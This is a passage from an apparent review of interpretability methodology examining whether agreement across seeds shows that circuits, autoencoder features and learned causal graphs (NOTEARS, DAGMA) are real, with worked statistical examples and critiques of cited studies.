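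Most of the disagreement about mechanisms comes from what the researchers varied. Makou and colleagues changed the prompt's words but kept its pattern, so the model could use the same computation throughout. Rai and colleagues often changed the pattern itself, for instance by moving the queried object from first to eighth place in a list, and the model may well solve those prompts differently. The two groups also test function differently. Makou and colleagues count correct answers, while Rai and colleagues measure how much of the model's logit difference a circuit recovers. The recovered difference can fall a long way before the top answer changes, so measuring it will reveal failures that counting correct answers misses.

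A circuit can also be too small to reproduce the behaviour fully. For entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits limited to 5% of the edges recovered only 60% of the behaviour, so some may have failed on a new variant because they were already incomplete. Mahale's smallest circuits are too weak to count as working circuits.

The results on single examples are harder to reconcile with Makou and colleagues' claim that structurally different circuits "implement the same computation". Equal accuracy is consistent with that claim but does not establish it, and the agreement figures they report appear to be only slightly above chance. Comparing the circuits' logit differences on each prompt would be more informative than comparing right and wrong answers, because it would use every prompt, not just the few on which a circuit fails.

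## Stability of learned causal graphs

Methods that build causal graphs over features usually work from recorded activations, so they can use only the statistical dependencies between features. Several graphs can imply exactly the same dependencies, and rerunning a method with new seeds can't show which of them is right.

### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Suppose feature X influences Y and Y influences Z, so the graph is X → Y → Z. X and Z are then correlated, but not among examples with the same value of Y, because all of X's influence on Z passes through Y. The reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, and the fork, X ← Y → Z, imply the same two facts. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. The collider, X → Y ← Z, is not equivalent to them, because it makes X and Z independent overall but dependent among examples with the same value of Y.

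All four graphs connect the same pairs of features, but Jaccard overlap depends on whether the comparison counts direction.

| Graphs compared | Markov equivalent | *J* with direction | *J* without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain and reversed chain | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Chain and fork | yes | 0.33 | 1 |
| Chain and collider | no | 0.33 | 1 |

If a method picked one of the three equivalent graphs at random in each run, its mean directed overlap would be 0.48, even though it had learned everything the independences can reveal. A method that broke ties by a fixed rule would score 1 without having learned more.

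Comparing equivalence classes is fairer. Each class is drawn as one graph, with an arrow only where every graph in the class has that arrow and undirected lines for the other connections. The two chains and the fork all become X – Y – Z, while the collider keeps both arrows.

Finding the remaining directions requires further assumptions. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) lists several sets of assumptions that single out one graph. One is that all relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. Another is that all relationships are linear and every variable has Gaussian noise of the same variance. The second matters for the methods researchers have applied to features, because whether it holds depends on the units in which each variable is measured.

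### How NOTEARS and DAGMA choose a graph

The number of possible acyclic graphs grows so quickly with the number of variables that no program can check them all. NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the search with an optimization over a matrix of weights *W*. It combines the same three parts as the objective of Meherab and colleagues: a least-squares error, a sparsity penalty and a function *h* that rules out loops. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, give that function as

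$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(e^{W\circ W}\right) - d$$

Here *d* is the number of variables, and *W*∘*W* is the matrix of squared weights. The function sums over every path that follows the arrows from a variable back to itself, so it is zero only when the graph has no loops. For two variables joined in both directions with weights *a* and *b*, it equals 2cosh(*ab*) − 2, which is 0.063 when both weights are 0.5 and zero when either weight is zero.

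The optimizer starts with no arrows and at first allows loops. It then raises the penalty on *h* until at least one arrow in each loop has a weight of almost zero. Kaiser and Sipos found that the first round of optimization largely determines which arrows remain.

DAGMA, published by Bello and colleagues in 2022, uses a different function to rule out loops:

$$h_s(W) = -\log\det(sI - W\circ W) + d\log s$$

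With *s* = 1, the two-variable loop above scores 0.065, almost the same as before. The linear version of DAGMA keeps the least-squares term, which causes the problem described next.

*Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) describes NOTEARS as "fully deterministic" when the data and settings are the same. Changing the seed without changing the data or the starting point will therefore produce the same graph, like the repeats of circuit discovery that could only give one result.

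### Directions that come from the variances

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph), showed that these methods can infer the direction of an arrow from the variances of the variables. For example, suppose that *B* equals *A* plus independent noise, and that *A* and the noise each have variance 1. The squared error of a graph is the variance of its first variable plus the variance left in the second after regressing it on the first.

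| Scale of the data | Error of *A* → *B* | Error of *B* → *A* | Graph with the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.5 | *A* → *B* |
| *A* multiplied by 10 | 101 | 52 | *B* → *A* |
| Both scaled to a variance of 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |

With two variables, least squares always points the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. Multiplying *A* by 10 only changes its units, like switching from centimetres to millimetres, but reverses the arrow. The reversed arrow would also appear under every seed.

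The methods performed well in tests because variance tends to increase along the arrows in simulated data, as each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common benchmark settings. They built a baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the raw data, this baseline matched NOTEARS and the related method GOLEM. When they standardized the data by scaling every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS did far worse.

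Other groups have reproduced this dependence on scale. In a four-variable example by Kaiser and Sipos, NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the raw data but reversed an arrow on the standardized data. When they multiplied one variable by increasingly large factors, it changed from a source of arrows into a target. Seng and colleagues used rescaling to steer the method towards graphs chosen in advance. For example, they turned a three-variable chain into a reversed chain or a fork, and every attempt succeeded when they could rescale all the variables.

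DAGMA has the same weakness. Yi and colleagues measured error as the number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to reach the true graph. In one set of tests with ten variables, standardization raised the average error from 2.0 to 25.7 for DAGMA and from 3.2 to 24.7 for NOTEARS. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so both methods were wrong about more than half of the pairs on average. Yi and colleagues found that methods of this type performed well under most other violations of their assumptions.

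### Disagreement about the explanation

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accept that performance drops after standardization but dispute the reason. In their three-variable example, variance rises along every arrow, yet the least-squares error calculated from their parameters is lower for a graph with one arrow reversed (1.92) than for the true graph (2.00). NOTEARS therefore does not simply sort variables by variance.

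They suggest standardization breaks the assumption of equal noise variances. If two variables have the same noise variance but different total variances, dividing each by its own standard deviation makes their noise variances unequal. In simulations with 50 variables and an average of four connections each, the largest noise variance after standardization was about 2,079 times the smallest. The known guarantee for least squares requires this ratio to be close to 1.

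The two explanations are compatible, and some evidence suggests that both effects contribute. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) tested NOTEARS on simulated data whose variables are standardized during generation. NOTEARS did better on these data than on data standardized afterwards, but best on unstandardized data. The paper suggests that standardizing afterwards violates the noise assumption more severely.

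Both explanations raise the same concern for features, whose variance depends on how often and how strongly they activate. If two features have a strength of 2 whenever they are active, but one is active on half of the questions and the other on 2%, their variances are 1 and 0.08. Nothing suggests that features with such different variances have equal noise, or that rarely active features tend to be causes. If the same features are frequent and the same ones are rare in every run, that alone can make the arrows point the same way each time.

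The pattern also varies across real systems. Variance tends to fall along the causal order in the river data that *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) examined, but it rises in data from a laboratory device called the Causal Chamber. On a protein-signalling dataset, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Standardizing the coefficients removes the influence of scale, but it doesn't determine which way the arrows point. Kaiser and Sipos warn that when all variances are about equal, the direction of an arrow is "subject to randomness". *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proposes a score whose exact solutions are the same before and after standardization. For Gaussian data, the choice of units then doesn't affect the result if the optimizer finds the exact solution, but Markov equivalent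 graphs still can't be distinguished without further assumptions.

Good results on standardized simulations can be misleading too. In a simulated chain where every weight and every noise variance is 1, the correlations across the first three arrows are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Standardization leaves these correlations unchanged, so a program can guess which way the arrows point by checking which way the correlations rise.

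The shape of a random graph also reveals its causal order. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) count each variable's ancestors and everything descended from them. This count never falls along the causal order. In random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, sorting variables by this count comes close to the true order, and the count can be estimated from correlations alone. In the real-world graphs they examined, the agreement ranged from chance level to almost perfect. A method's success on random graphs is therefore weak evidence that it can find the direction of arrows between features.

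### A stable score and a stable graph

The Causal Concept Graphs of Meherab and colleagues come from this family of methods. The preprint describes the approach as "DAGMA-style", but its formula for ruling out loops is the one from NOTEARS. Meherab and colleagues base their claim of stability on what they call the Causal Fidelity Score, which was 5.654 ± 0.625 in the first version, from March 2026.

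To compute the score, Meherab and colleagues take the fitted matrix *W* and the table of feature coefficients *C*. They set feature *i* to zero and measure how much the linear model's predictions change for the features that *i* points to. Because the model is linear, the average change simplifies to

$$\Delta_i = \|c_i\|_1 \times \operatorname{mean}_{j}\,|W_{ij}|$$

where *c_i* is the column of coefficients for feature *i*, and the mean is over the features it points to. GPT-2 never runs during this calculation. The "intervention" multiplies numbers that are already in the table by weights that the regression has already estimated, so the effect exists by construction whenever *W* contains an arrow. If an arrow in *W* were false, the score would still count it.

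The score then compares features chosen with the help of the graph to features chosen at random:

$$\mathrm{CFS} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random}},\,0.001)},\ 10\right)\right]$$

Random features without outgoing arrows have an effect of zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001. If a chosen feature has an effect of 0.5 and three random features have effects of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the ratios are 1, 1.25 and 10. The score is then 4.1, even though the chosen feature is hardly stronger than the two random features that have arrows.

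Sparser graphs give more of these easy comparisons. If 226 arrows were placed at random in an acyclic graph of 64 features, about 14% of the features would have no outgoing arrow. With half as many arrows, the share would be 27%. A stronger sparsity penalty can therefore raise the score without making any arrow more accurate.

Meherab and colleagues say that most randomly drawn features have no outgoing arrows, and argue that the limits of 0.001 and 10 make the score conservative. The limits do keep the ratios finite in these cases, but comparing the chosen feature with one that has no arrows gives little information about how accurate the chosen feature's arrows are. The score would be more informative without these comparisons.

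The reported averages also suggest that the choice of 0.001 as the floor matters. The random baseline scored 1.032. Suppose this baseline compares two random features with the same formula, and every feature with arrows has an effect of at least 0.01, ten times the floor. If just over half of the features had no arrows, the baseline would score about 2.5. If far more had none, the baseline could be near 1, but the chosen features would score well above the reported 5.654. So if most features do lack arrows, many effects must be below 0.01, and a different floor would have given a different score.

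The comparison with other methods is also circular. Choosing features by a form of causal tracing gave a score of 3.382, and ranking them by the autoencoder alone gave 2.479. But the score uses the weights in *W* to measure every feature's effect, so a method that also uses *W* to choose features has an advantage.

The spread of ±0.625 does not measure how much the graphs vary either. It covers 15 runs, five seeds on each of three sets of questions, so it mixes differences between seeds with differences between datasets. Two runs can also get the same score from graphs with no arrow in common, for example if one finds *A* → *B* and *A* → *C* and the other finds *D* → *E* and *D* → *F* with the same weights and activity.

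The graphs may not have varied between seeds. In their preprint, Meherab and colleagues report a single arrow count for each dataset. This would be consistent with fitting one graph per dataset and using the seeds only to vary the random features in the comparison, but it does not establish that they did so.

The arrows are also doubtful for a reason unrelated to seeds. All the features in a graph come from one layer of GPT-2 Medium, averaged over the tokens of each question. Changing one of these features affects later layers but not the other features in the same layer, so an arrow between two of them can't be a direct influence in the computation that produced the data. The dependence more likely comes from common causes in earlier layers or in the question itself, but NOTEARS and DAGMA assume that there are no hidden common causes.

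### The density of an acyclic graph

Meherab and colleagues calculate densities of 5.5% to 6.3% by dividing the number of arrows by 64², which counts possible arrows from a feature to itself. Excluding those leaves 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible arrows, so the density of the sparsest graph, which has 226 arrows, rises from 5.5% to 5.6%.

An acyclic graph can use at most half of the ordered pairs, because *A* → *B* and *B* → *A* together form a loop. The 226 arrows are therefore 11.2% of the maximum of 2,016. The chance level depends on this percentage if the runs share an order of features, so that every arrow points from an earlier feature to a later one. Otherwise, it depends on the percentage of all ordered pairs.

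| Assumption about two random 226-arrow graphs | Candidate arrows | Density | Chance level of *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated orders | 4,032 | 5.6% | 0.029 |
| Same order | 2,016 | 11.2% | 0.059 |
| Same order, and arrows leave only the first 30 features | 1,455 | 15.5% | 0.084 |

The second row is the natural baseline if the variances determine the order and stay similar between runs. The third row is a hypothetical case based on the remark that most features have no outgoing arrows. If the same few features are the sources in every run, perhaps because of their variances, two graphs will overlap more even when their arrows lead to random targets. An overlap of 0.5 would be far above all three baselines. An overlap of 0.1 would be more than three times the first baseline but only slightly above the third.

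Some causal graphs allow arrows in both directions between a pair of variables. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) builds graphs over concepts that a language model finds in text. It allows loops because the concepts may influence one another, so every ordered pair of concepts is a candidate for an arrow. The method also has the model write altered versions of the texts and uses them as data alongside the originals.

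### What a seed test of these graphs would report

To test whether Causal Concept Graphs are stable across seeds, researchers would have to publish the graph from each run and say what the seed changed. Drawing new questions would be an especially important test, because Meherab and colleagues fitted each graph to only 300 questions and evaluated it on the same ones.

The report should give the overlap both with and without direction. Suppose two 226-arrow graphs connect 180 of the same pairs. Ignoring direction, *J* is 180/272, or 0.66. If the arrows agree on half of those pairs, as expected by chance, the directed overlap is 90/362, or 0.25. Readers who saw only the second figure might think the runs had found mostly different relationships, even though they agreed on most of the connections and only their agreement on direction was no better than chance. Comparing equivalence classes would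 also show how many of the reversed arrows matter, because only some reversals change the implied independences.

The whole test should then be repeated on standardized coefficients. If the directions agree between runs on the raw data but become unstable after standardization, the agreement probably came from the variances. Directions that remain stable after standardization could still be wrong because of hidden common causes.

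Shuffling each feature's values separately, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann did with genes, would show how many arrows the method finds when the features are unrelated. A score like the one Meherab and colleagues report would mean more if it came from changing a feature inside GPT-2 and measuring features in a later layer.

### Disagreement between methods, and averaging over it

Even if every seed gives the same graph, another discovery method may give a different one. Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025), in *Shaky Structures*, tested four methods on 23 datasets about software projects. In one experiment, they picked a dataset and two of the methods at random, applied both methods to the dataset, and repeated this 100 times. The median directed overlap between the two graphs was 0.25.

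Two graphs of the same size with an overlap of 0.25 share 40% of their edges, so each lacks 60% of the other's edges. They instead interpret the overlap to mean that one method usually misses three-quarters of the edges that another finds. If the methods chose directions at random, graphs with this overlap would share 80% of their connections regardless of direction. We therefore can't tell from the directed overlap alone whether the methods disagree about which variables are related or only about the direction of influence.

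Some of the disagreement is also expected because the methods make different kinds of claims. PC and GES return an equivalence class and leave some connections undirected. LiNGAM uses non-Gaussian noise to direct every connection, and FCI allows for hidden common causes. Hulse and colleagues acknowledge that the random design may overstate the problem, and that graphs from consecutive releases of one project were much more stable. Still, more than half of the edges typically changed across their experiments, which included drawing different 90% samples of the data. Between one pair of releases, the graph changed from bugs causing more lines of code to lines of code causing bugs.

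One response to unstable graphs is to combine them. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with about ten candidate graphs from different methods or settings. The procedure fits each candidate on half of the data, gives more weight to candidates that better predict the other half, and averages the weights over repeated splits. It then scores each arrow's importance by how consistently the arrow appears across the weighted candidates, and keeps the arrows that score above a cut-off.

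This differs from stability selection because the candidates don't count equally, and because the final graph must not contain loops. A simple majority vote can produce a loop. Suppose three equally weighted candidates are *A* → *B* → *C*, *B* → *C* → *A* and *C* → *A* → *B*. Each of the arrows *A* → *B*, *B* → *C* and *C* → *A* appears in two of the three, so a majority vote keeps all three arrows, which form a loop. Since every acyclic candidate lacks at least one arrow of any loop, the three arrows can't all have an importance above two thirds, but ruling out longer loops requires a higher cut-off.

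Wu, Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated random, hub and chain graphs, whose true structure is known. They report that it matched or exceeded the best single candidate and outperformed averaging over bootstrap samples. Combining methods can therefore recover more of a true graph than using one alone, at least when the data fit the model.

However, the model assumes that every variable has Gaussian noise of the same variance, so the weights depend on the units of measurement. In the earlier example with *A* and *B*, the correct graph has a log-likelihood advantage of about 0.22 per observation on the original scale. With 100 held-out observations and the default settings, it gets practically all the weight. Multiplying *A* by 10 gives the wrong graph an advantage of about 0.66 per observation, and practically all the weight goes to that graph instead. The average would be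 equally stable over repeated splits in both cases.

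## Whether agreement between runs shows that a structure is real

In the example where someone multiplies *A* by 10, the averaging procedure would return the wrong arrow on every split of the data. In the example with heads P and Q, two runs would return different edges even though both circuits work. Whether runs agree therefore does not settle whether a structure is real. Researchers still draw conclusions from both agreement and disagreement, usually without writing out the argument.

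The argument from agreement has this form:

1. Several runs returned the same structure.
2. If the structure were an artefact of the method, the runs would have returned different structures.
3. Therefore the structure is real.

The argument from disagreement has this form:

1. If the structure were real, every run would have found it.
2. The runs returned different structures.
3. Therefore the structure is not real.

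Both arguments are logically valid, so their conclusions are as credible as their premises. In each, the doubtful premise is the one that begins with "if".

Published papers tend to make milder claims about what agreement between runs shows. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into categories. Across five seeds, 93.3% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the paper concludes that the categories come mainly from the geometry of the activations rather than from the seed. By contrast, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features recur across seeds, and concludes that this limits the reliability of claims based on individual features.

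### What the argument from disagreement assumes

A real structure will turn up in every run only if the network has just one structure that fits the description and each run uses enough data to find it. The method must also be consistent, meaning that its result approaches the correct one as the data grow, and the results of different runs must be in comparable units.

If a model has redundant components, several circuits can do the same job, so the assumption that there is a single circuit to find is wrong. The assumption that enough data will recover every edge also fails for edges whose scores are close to the cut-off, because even a large sample of prompts may leave them out.

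Consistency is harder to check, because researchers seldom know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. They gave each autoencoder the correct numbers of total and active features. When all the features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK autoencoders, which choose the highest-scoring features across a whole batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variance.

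Korznikov and colleagues don't report how much the features from different seeds overlap on these data. Disagreement between two BatchTopK runs would not have been evidence against the 3,200 features, which existed by construction. If the runs had agreed, almost all of the directions they shared would not have been true features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A real feature can therefore be missing from most runs if it is rare.

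Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that decoder directions in real autoencoders tend to stay close to their random initial values during training. They suggest that training may reduce the error through small adjustments without changing what most features represent. If they are right, part of the disagreement between seeds comes from those initial values and has little to do with the language model.

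The analyst's settings matter too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders of three sizes across training seeds.

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

If disagreement showed that features were unreal, a researcher could make the features of a network less real by training a larger dictionary. The number of recurring features tells the opposite story, since the largest dictionary has 38 times as many as the smallest. (The largest dictionary also allowed 64 active features per input instead of 32, so size was not the only difference.)

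The last assumption, that units are comparable, fails when two runs describe the same region of activation space with different directions. As further evidence of this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a feature's decoder direction whether the feature fails to recur. It worked almost as well on features from another run as on features from the run it was trained on, with an F1 score of up to about 0.73 (1 would be perfect). The features that fail to recur therefore come from a recognizable part of the space in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

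A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) argue in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* that an interpretation is unlikely to be close to the truth if it changes dramatically under small perturbations. This is reasonable for claims about a particular item. If a researcher says that a certain edge is necessary for a behaviour, and another run returns a fully faithful circuit without that edge, the second result counts against the claim that the edge is necessary, but not against the claim that it has an effect.

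### Artefacts that survive a new seed

The argument from agreement works only if artefacts change from run to run, which happens only if whatever produces them changes. For example, a discovery method that ranked edges by the size of their weights and ignored the prompts would return the same edges for indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and random text. Causal discovery methods that order features by variance, described in the previous section, are a less obvious case.

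*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases from across the field. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity with the standard analysis of the time. Under the paper's narrow definition, an interpretability method produces a dead salmon if someone runs the whole analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation.

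Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed a lot. Maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later objected that the choice of image tasks confounded the comparison, so some of the results may reflect the tasks more than the methods.

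Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network with a randomised one, not two networks trained from different seeds. But a saliency map that looks the same after the weights are randomised would probably also look the same for two such networks.

#### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made randomised versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version of each was the model before any training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector,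 so that nothing in the input was consistent.

They trained TopK autoencoders on all of these, sampled 100 features from each, and scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it was active. In the larger models, features from randomised networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored near chance. In one untrained network, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers".

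Heap and colleagues cite two studies that did find a clear difference between trained and random networks. In Bricken and colleagues (2023), the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In Karvonen and colleagues (2024), autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained models of board games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw a gap in their smallest model, and that it narrowed as models grew. They add that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way that concepts in language are.

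Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders have found learned features in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them. A different measurement did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, whereas in randomised models they stayed tied to one token or a few.

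These features may not be artefacts. Text consists of sparse combinations of words and topics, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may largely preserve this structure. A feature for "trainers" in an untrained network would then correctly describe the activations, and would be an artefact only if someone presented it as something the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues used five seeds for the 70-million-parameter model to put error bars on the scores, but they don't report whether the same features recurred. Some might, because a common word always enters the network as the same vector, which gives every autoencoder run the same direction to find. Evidence from trained networks is mixed. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found single-word features among those that recur, but descriptions that mention substrings were much more common among those that don't. To settle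 the question, someone would have to measure feature overlap between runs on random networks.

#### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small experiment on BERT, a language model that researchers often use to classify text. It gives the model completely random weights and feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews. One analysis looks for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and the sentiment of the review, and finds several with a *p*-value below 0.05. Another trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations and predicts sentiment better than chance.

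A new seed should affect these two results differently. Suppose the first analysis makes 200 comparisons. About 10 will pass by chance, and if the hits in two random networks are independent, the networks will have 0.5 hits in common on average. Repeating the analysis on a fresh random network would then show that the hits arose by chance. But if both networks are given the same 300 sentences, an accidental difference between the positive and negative reviews, such as their length, could produce the same hits in both.

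The probe would probably reach much the same accuracy in every random network, because the activations still depend on which words a review contains. The paper also proposes a test that compares a result from a trained network with results from the same analysis of randomised networks. For probing, this test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes. It checks whether training makes a difference, not whether the same false positives recur.

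*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including probing, on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Probing is the only family rated fully reproducible, and it gets a "maybe" on the other two criteria. Sparse autoencoders are rated not reproducible.

The dead salmon paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, which helps to explain why reseeding detects some errors and misses others:

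- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the seed, the data or the settings, or the analyst has made many comparisons without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the analyst measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by treating the success of a probe as proof that the network uses the information.

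Repeated runs measure part of the estimation error. They can also provide some evidence of non-identifiability, if the search happens to find different explanations. They can't reveal misspecification or a mismatch, because every run uses the same form of explanation and measures the same quantity.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists met this problem long ago when they began to test people for abilities that nobody can observe directly. In measurement theory, reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements agree, and validity is the extent to which they capture what they are supposed to. A kitchen scale gives highly reliable readings of a book's weight, but those readings are not a valid measure of how well the book is written. (Gan and colleagues use "reliability" for closeness to the truth, which is nearer to what measurement theorists call validity.)

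The two are connected by a simple bound. Suppose each observed score *X* is the sum of a stable part *T* and a random error that is independent of everything else. Two measurements share only the stable part, so the correlation between them is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

This is the reliability. Now let *C* be the quantity the test is supposed to measure. Random error can't help *X* to track *C*, so the correlation between the two is

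$$\mathrm{corr}(X,C) = \mathrm{corr}(T,C)\,\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}$$

With a reliability of 0.64, validity can be at most 0.8. It can be zero at any reliability, even 1, because *T* may be stable but unrelated to *C*.

The bound applies to circuits if exactly one circuit is correct. Kuncheva's index equals the correlation between two edge lists of the same size, so it can serve as the reliability. The index was 0.54 for the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b, so a typical extraction could have a correlation of at most 0.73 with the correct circuit, if there is one.

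When many circuits are equally correct, the bound no longer limits how good each result can be. Suppose a behaviour needs one edge, and any of 100 edges will do. Each run picks one of them at random, so two runs pick the same edge 1% of the time and the reliability is about 0.01. The bound then limits the correlation between a run's edge list and any fixed list to 0.1, which the full list of 100 edges reaches. But every run has returned a working circuit with no unnecessary edges. The correlation measures how close a run's list is to one fixed list, but a run's circuit is correct if it matches any member of the set of correct circuits.

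The bound still holds for quantities that have one correct value in such a network, such as the effect of ablating a particular edge on a particular prompt. If estimates of these effects agree poorly between runs, redundancy does not explain the disagreement.

### How far agreement should change a belief

Instead of asking whether agreement proves that a structure is real, we can ask how much more likely it makes it. Let *p* be the probability that the structure is real before anyone compares runs, *r* the probability that a real structure repeats, and *a* the probability that an artefact repeats. By Bayes' theorem,

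$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{agreement}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,a}$$

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often artefacts of circuit discovery repeat. Suppose real structures repeat 80% of the time and artefacts 60% of the time, and that a structure is as likely to be real as not. Agreement between runs then raises the probability that the structure is real only from 50% to 57%. If controls, such as running the same method on a randomised network, remove most of the repeatable artefacts and so cut the artefacts' repeat rate to 10%, agreement raises that probability to 89%.

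| Rate at which artefacts repeat | Probability at the start | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 57% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 2% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio *r*/*a*, which is 1.3 in the upper rows and 8 in the lower ones. Even if real structures agree at a high rate, the ratio is close to 1 when artefacts agree nearly as often. When nothing random changes between runs, both rates are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and agreement does not change the probability that a structure is real.

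Disagreement between runs also can't settle whether a structure is real. In the table, it lowers the probability from 50% to 33% when artefacts often repeat, and to 18% when they rarely do. Redundancy makes disagreement weaker evidence, because real structures then repeat less often. If they repeated only 30% of the time and artefacts 10%, disagreement would lower the probability only to 44%.

More runs help less than one might expect. Suppose a structure has a 50% chance of being real, and each further run independently has an 80% chance of repeating a real structure and a 60% chance of repeating an artefact. Four repeats would then raise the probability that the structure is real to 76%. But perhaps 60% of artefacts always recur, because they come from the architecture or the scoring rule, and the other 40% never do. If real structures divide in the same way, 80% to 20%, the first repeat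 raises the probability to 57% and later ones don't change it. Extra runs add evidence only if an artefact that has recurred so far might not recur again, and changing the data or the type of ablation will often test this better than changing the seed.

The 15-feature autoencoder's match rate of 93.3% across seeds makes it very unlikely that its categories are accidents of one training run, as *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* concludes. But the match rate is much weaker evidence that the categories correspond to separate steps of reasoning. As the comparison of dictionary sizes showed, small dictionaries often recur well, because they have room only for the most prominent directions. If the most prominent differences between sentences were in length or punctuation, the autoencoder would find those just as consistently.

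### What stability is good for

Many researchers who ask for stability do not argue that agreement between runs shows a structure is real. Méloux and colleagues base their call for routine stability checks partly on *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2020), which sets out a general framework for data analysis built on the principles of predictability, computability and stability. Analysts first check a model against reality by testing how well it predicts new data. They drop a model that predicts badly before they examine whether its conclusions are stable. Conclusions are stable if they survive reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices, which is a much wider test than changing the seed. In this framework, a finding must meet the requirements of both predictability and stability, and stability alone is never enough to establish it.

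Accurate predictions don't remove the need to check stability. Gan and colleagues repeatedly split tabular datasets at random, fitted models to them, and compared the interpretations, such as rankings of the most important variables. The interpretations were notably less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable interpretations. No method was the most stable on every dataset. The study covers only tabular data, but if the same holds for circuits, high faithfulness does not imply high stability.

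Reseeding can also reveal artefacts that other tests miss. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network was set at random and kept fixed, or nearly fixed, during training. The partly random versions scored almost as well on the usual tests.

| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
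| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single features for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact through the features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one of the versions, the decoder directions never move from their random initial values. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare its features across seeds, but very few would match. The Gemma-2-2B autoencoder had 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, so the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.10, and practically no feature would reach 0.7. A test with independent seeds would therefore reject these features. If both runs used the same initial values, however, every feature would match perfectly despite being random.

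#### Circuit stability and generalization

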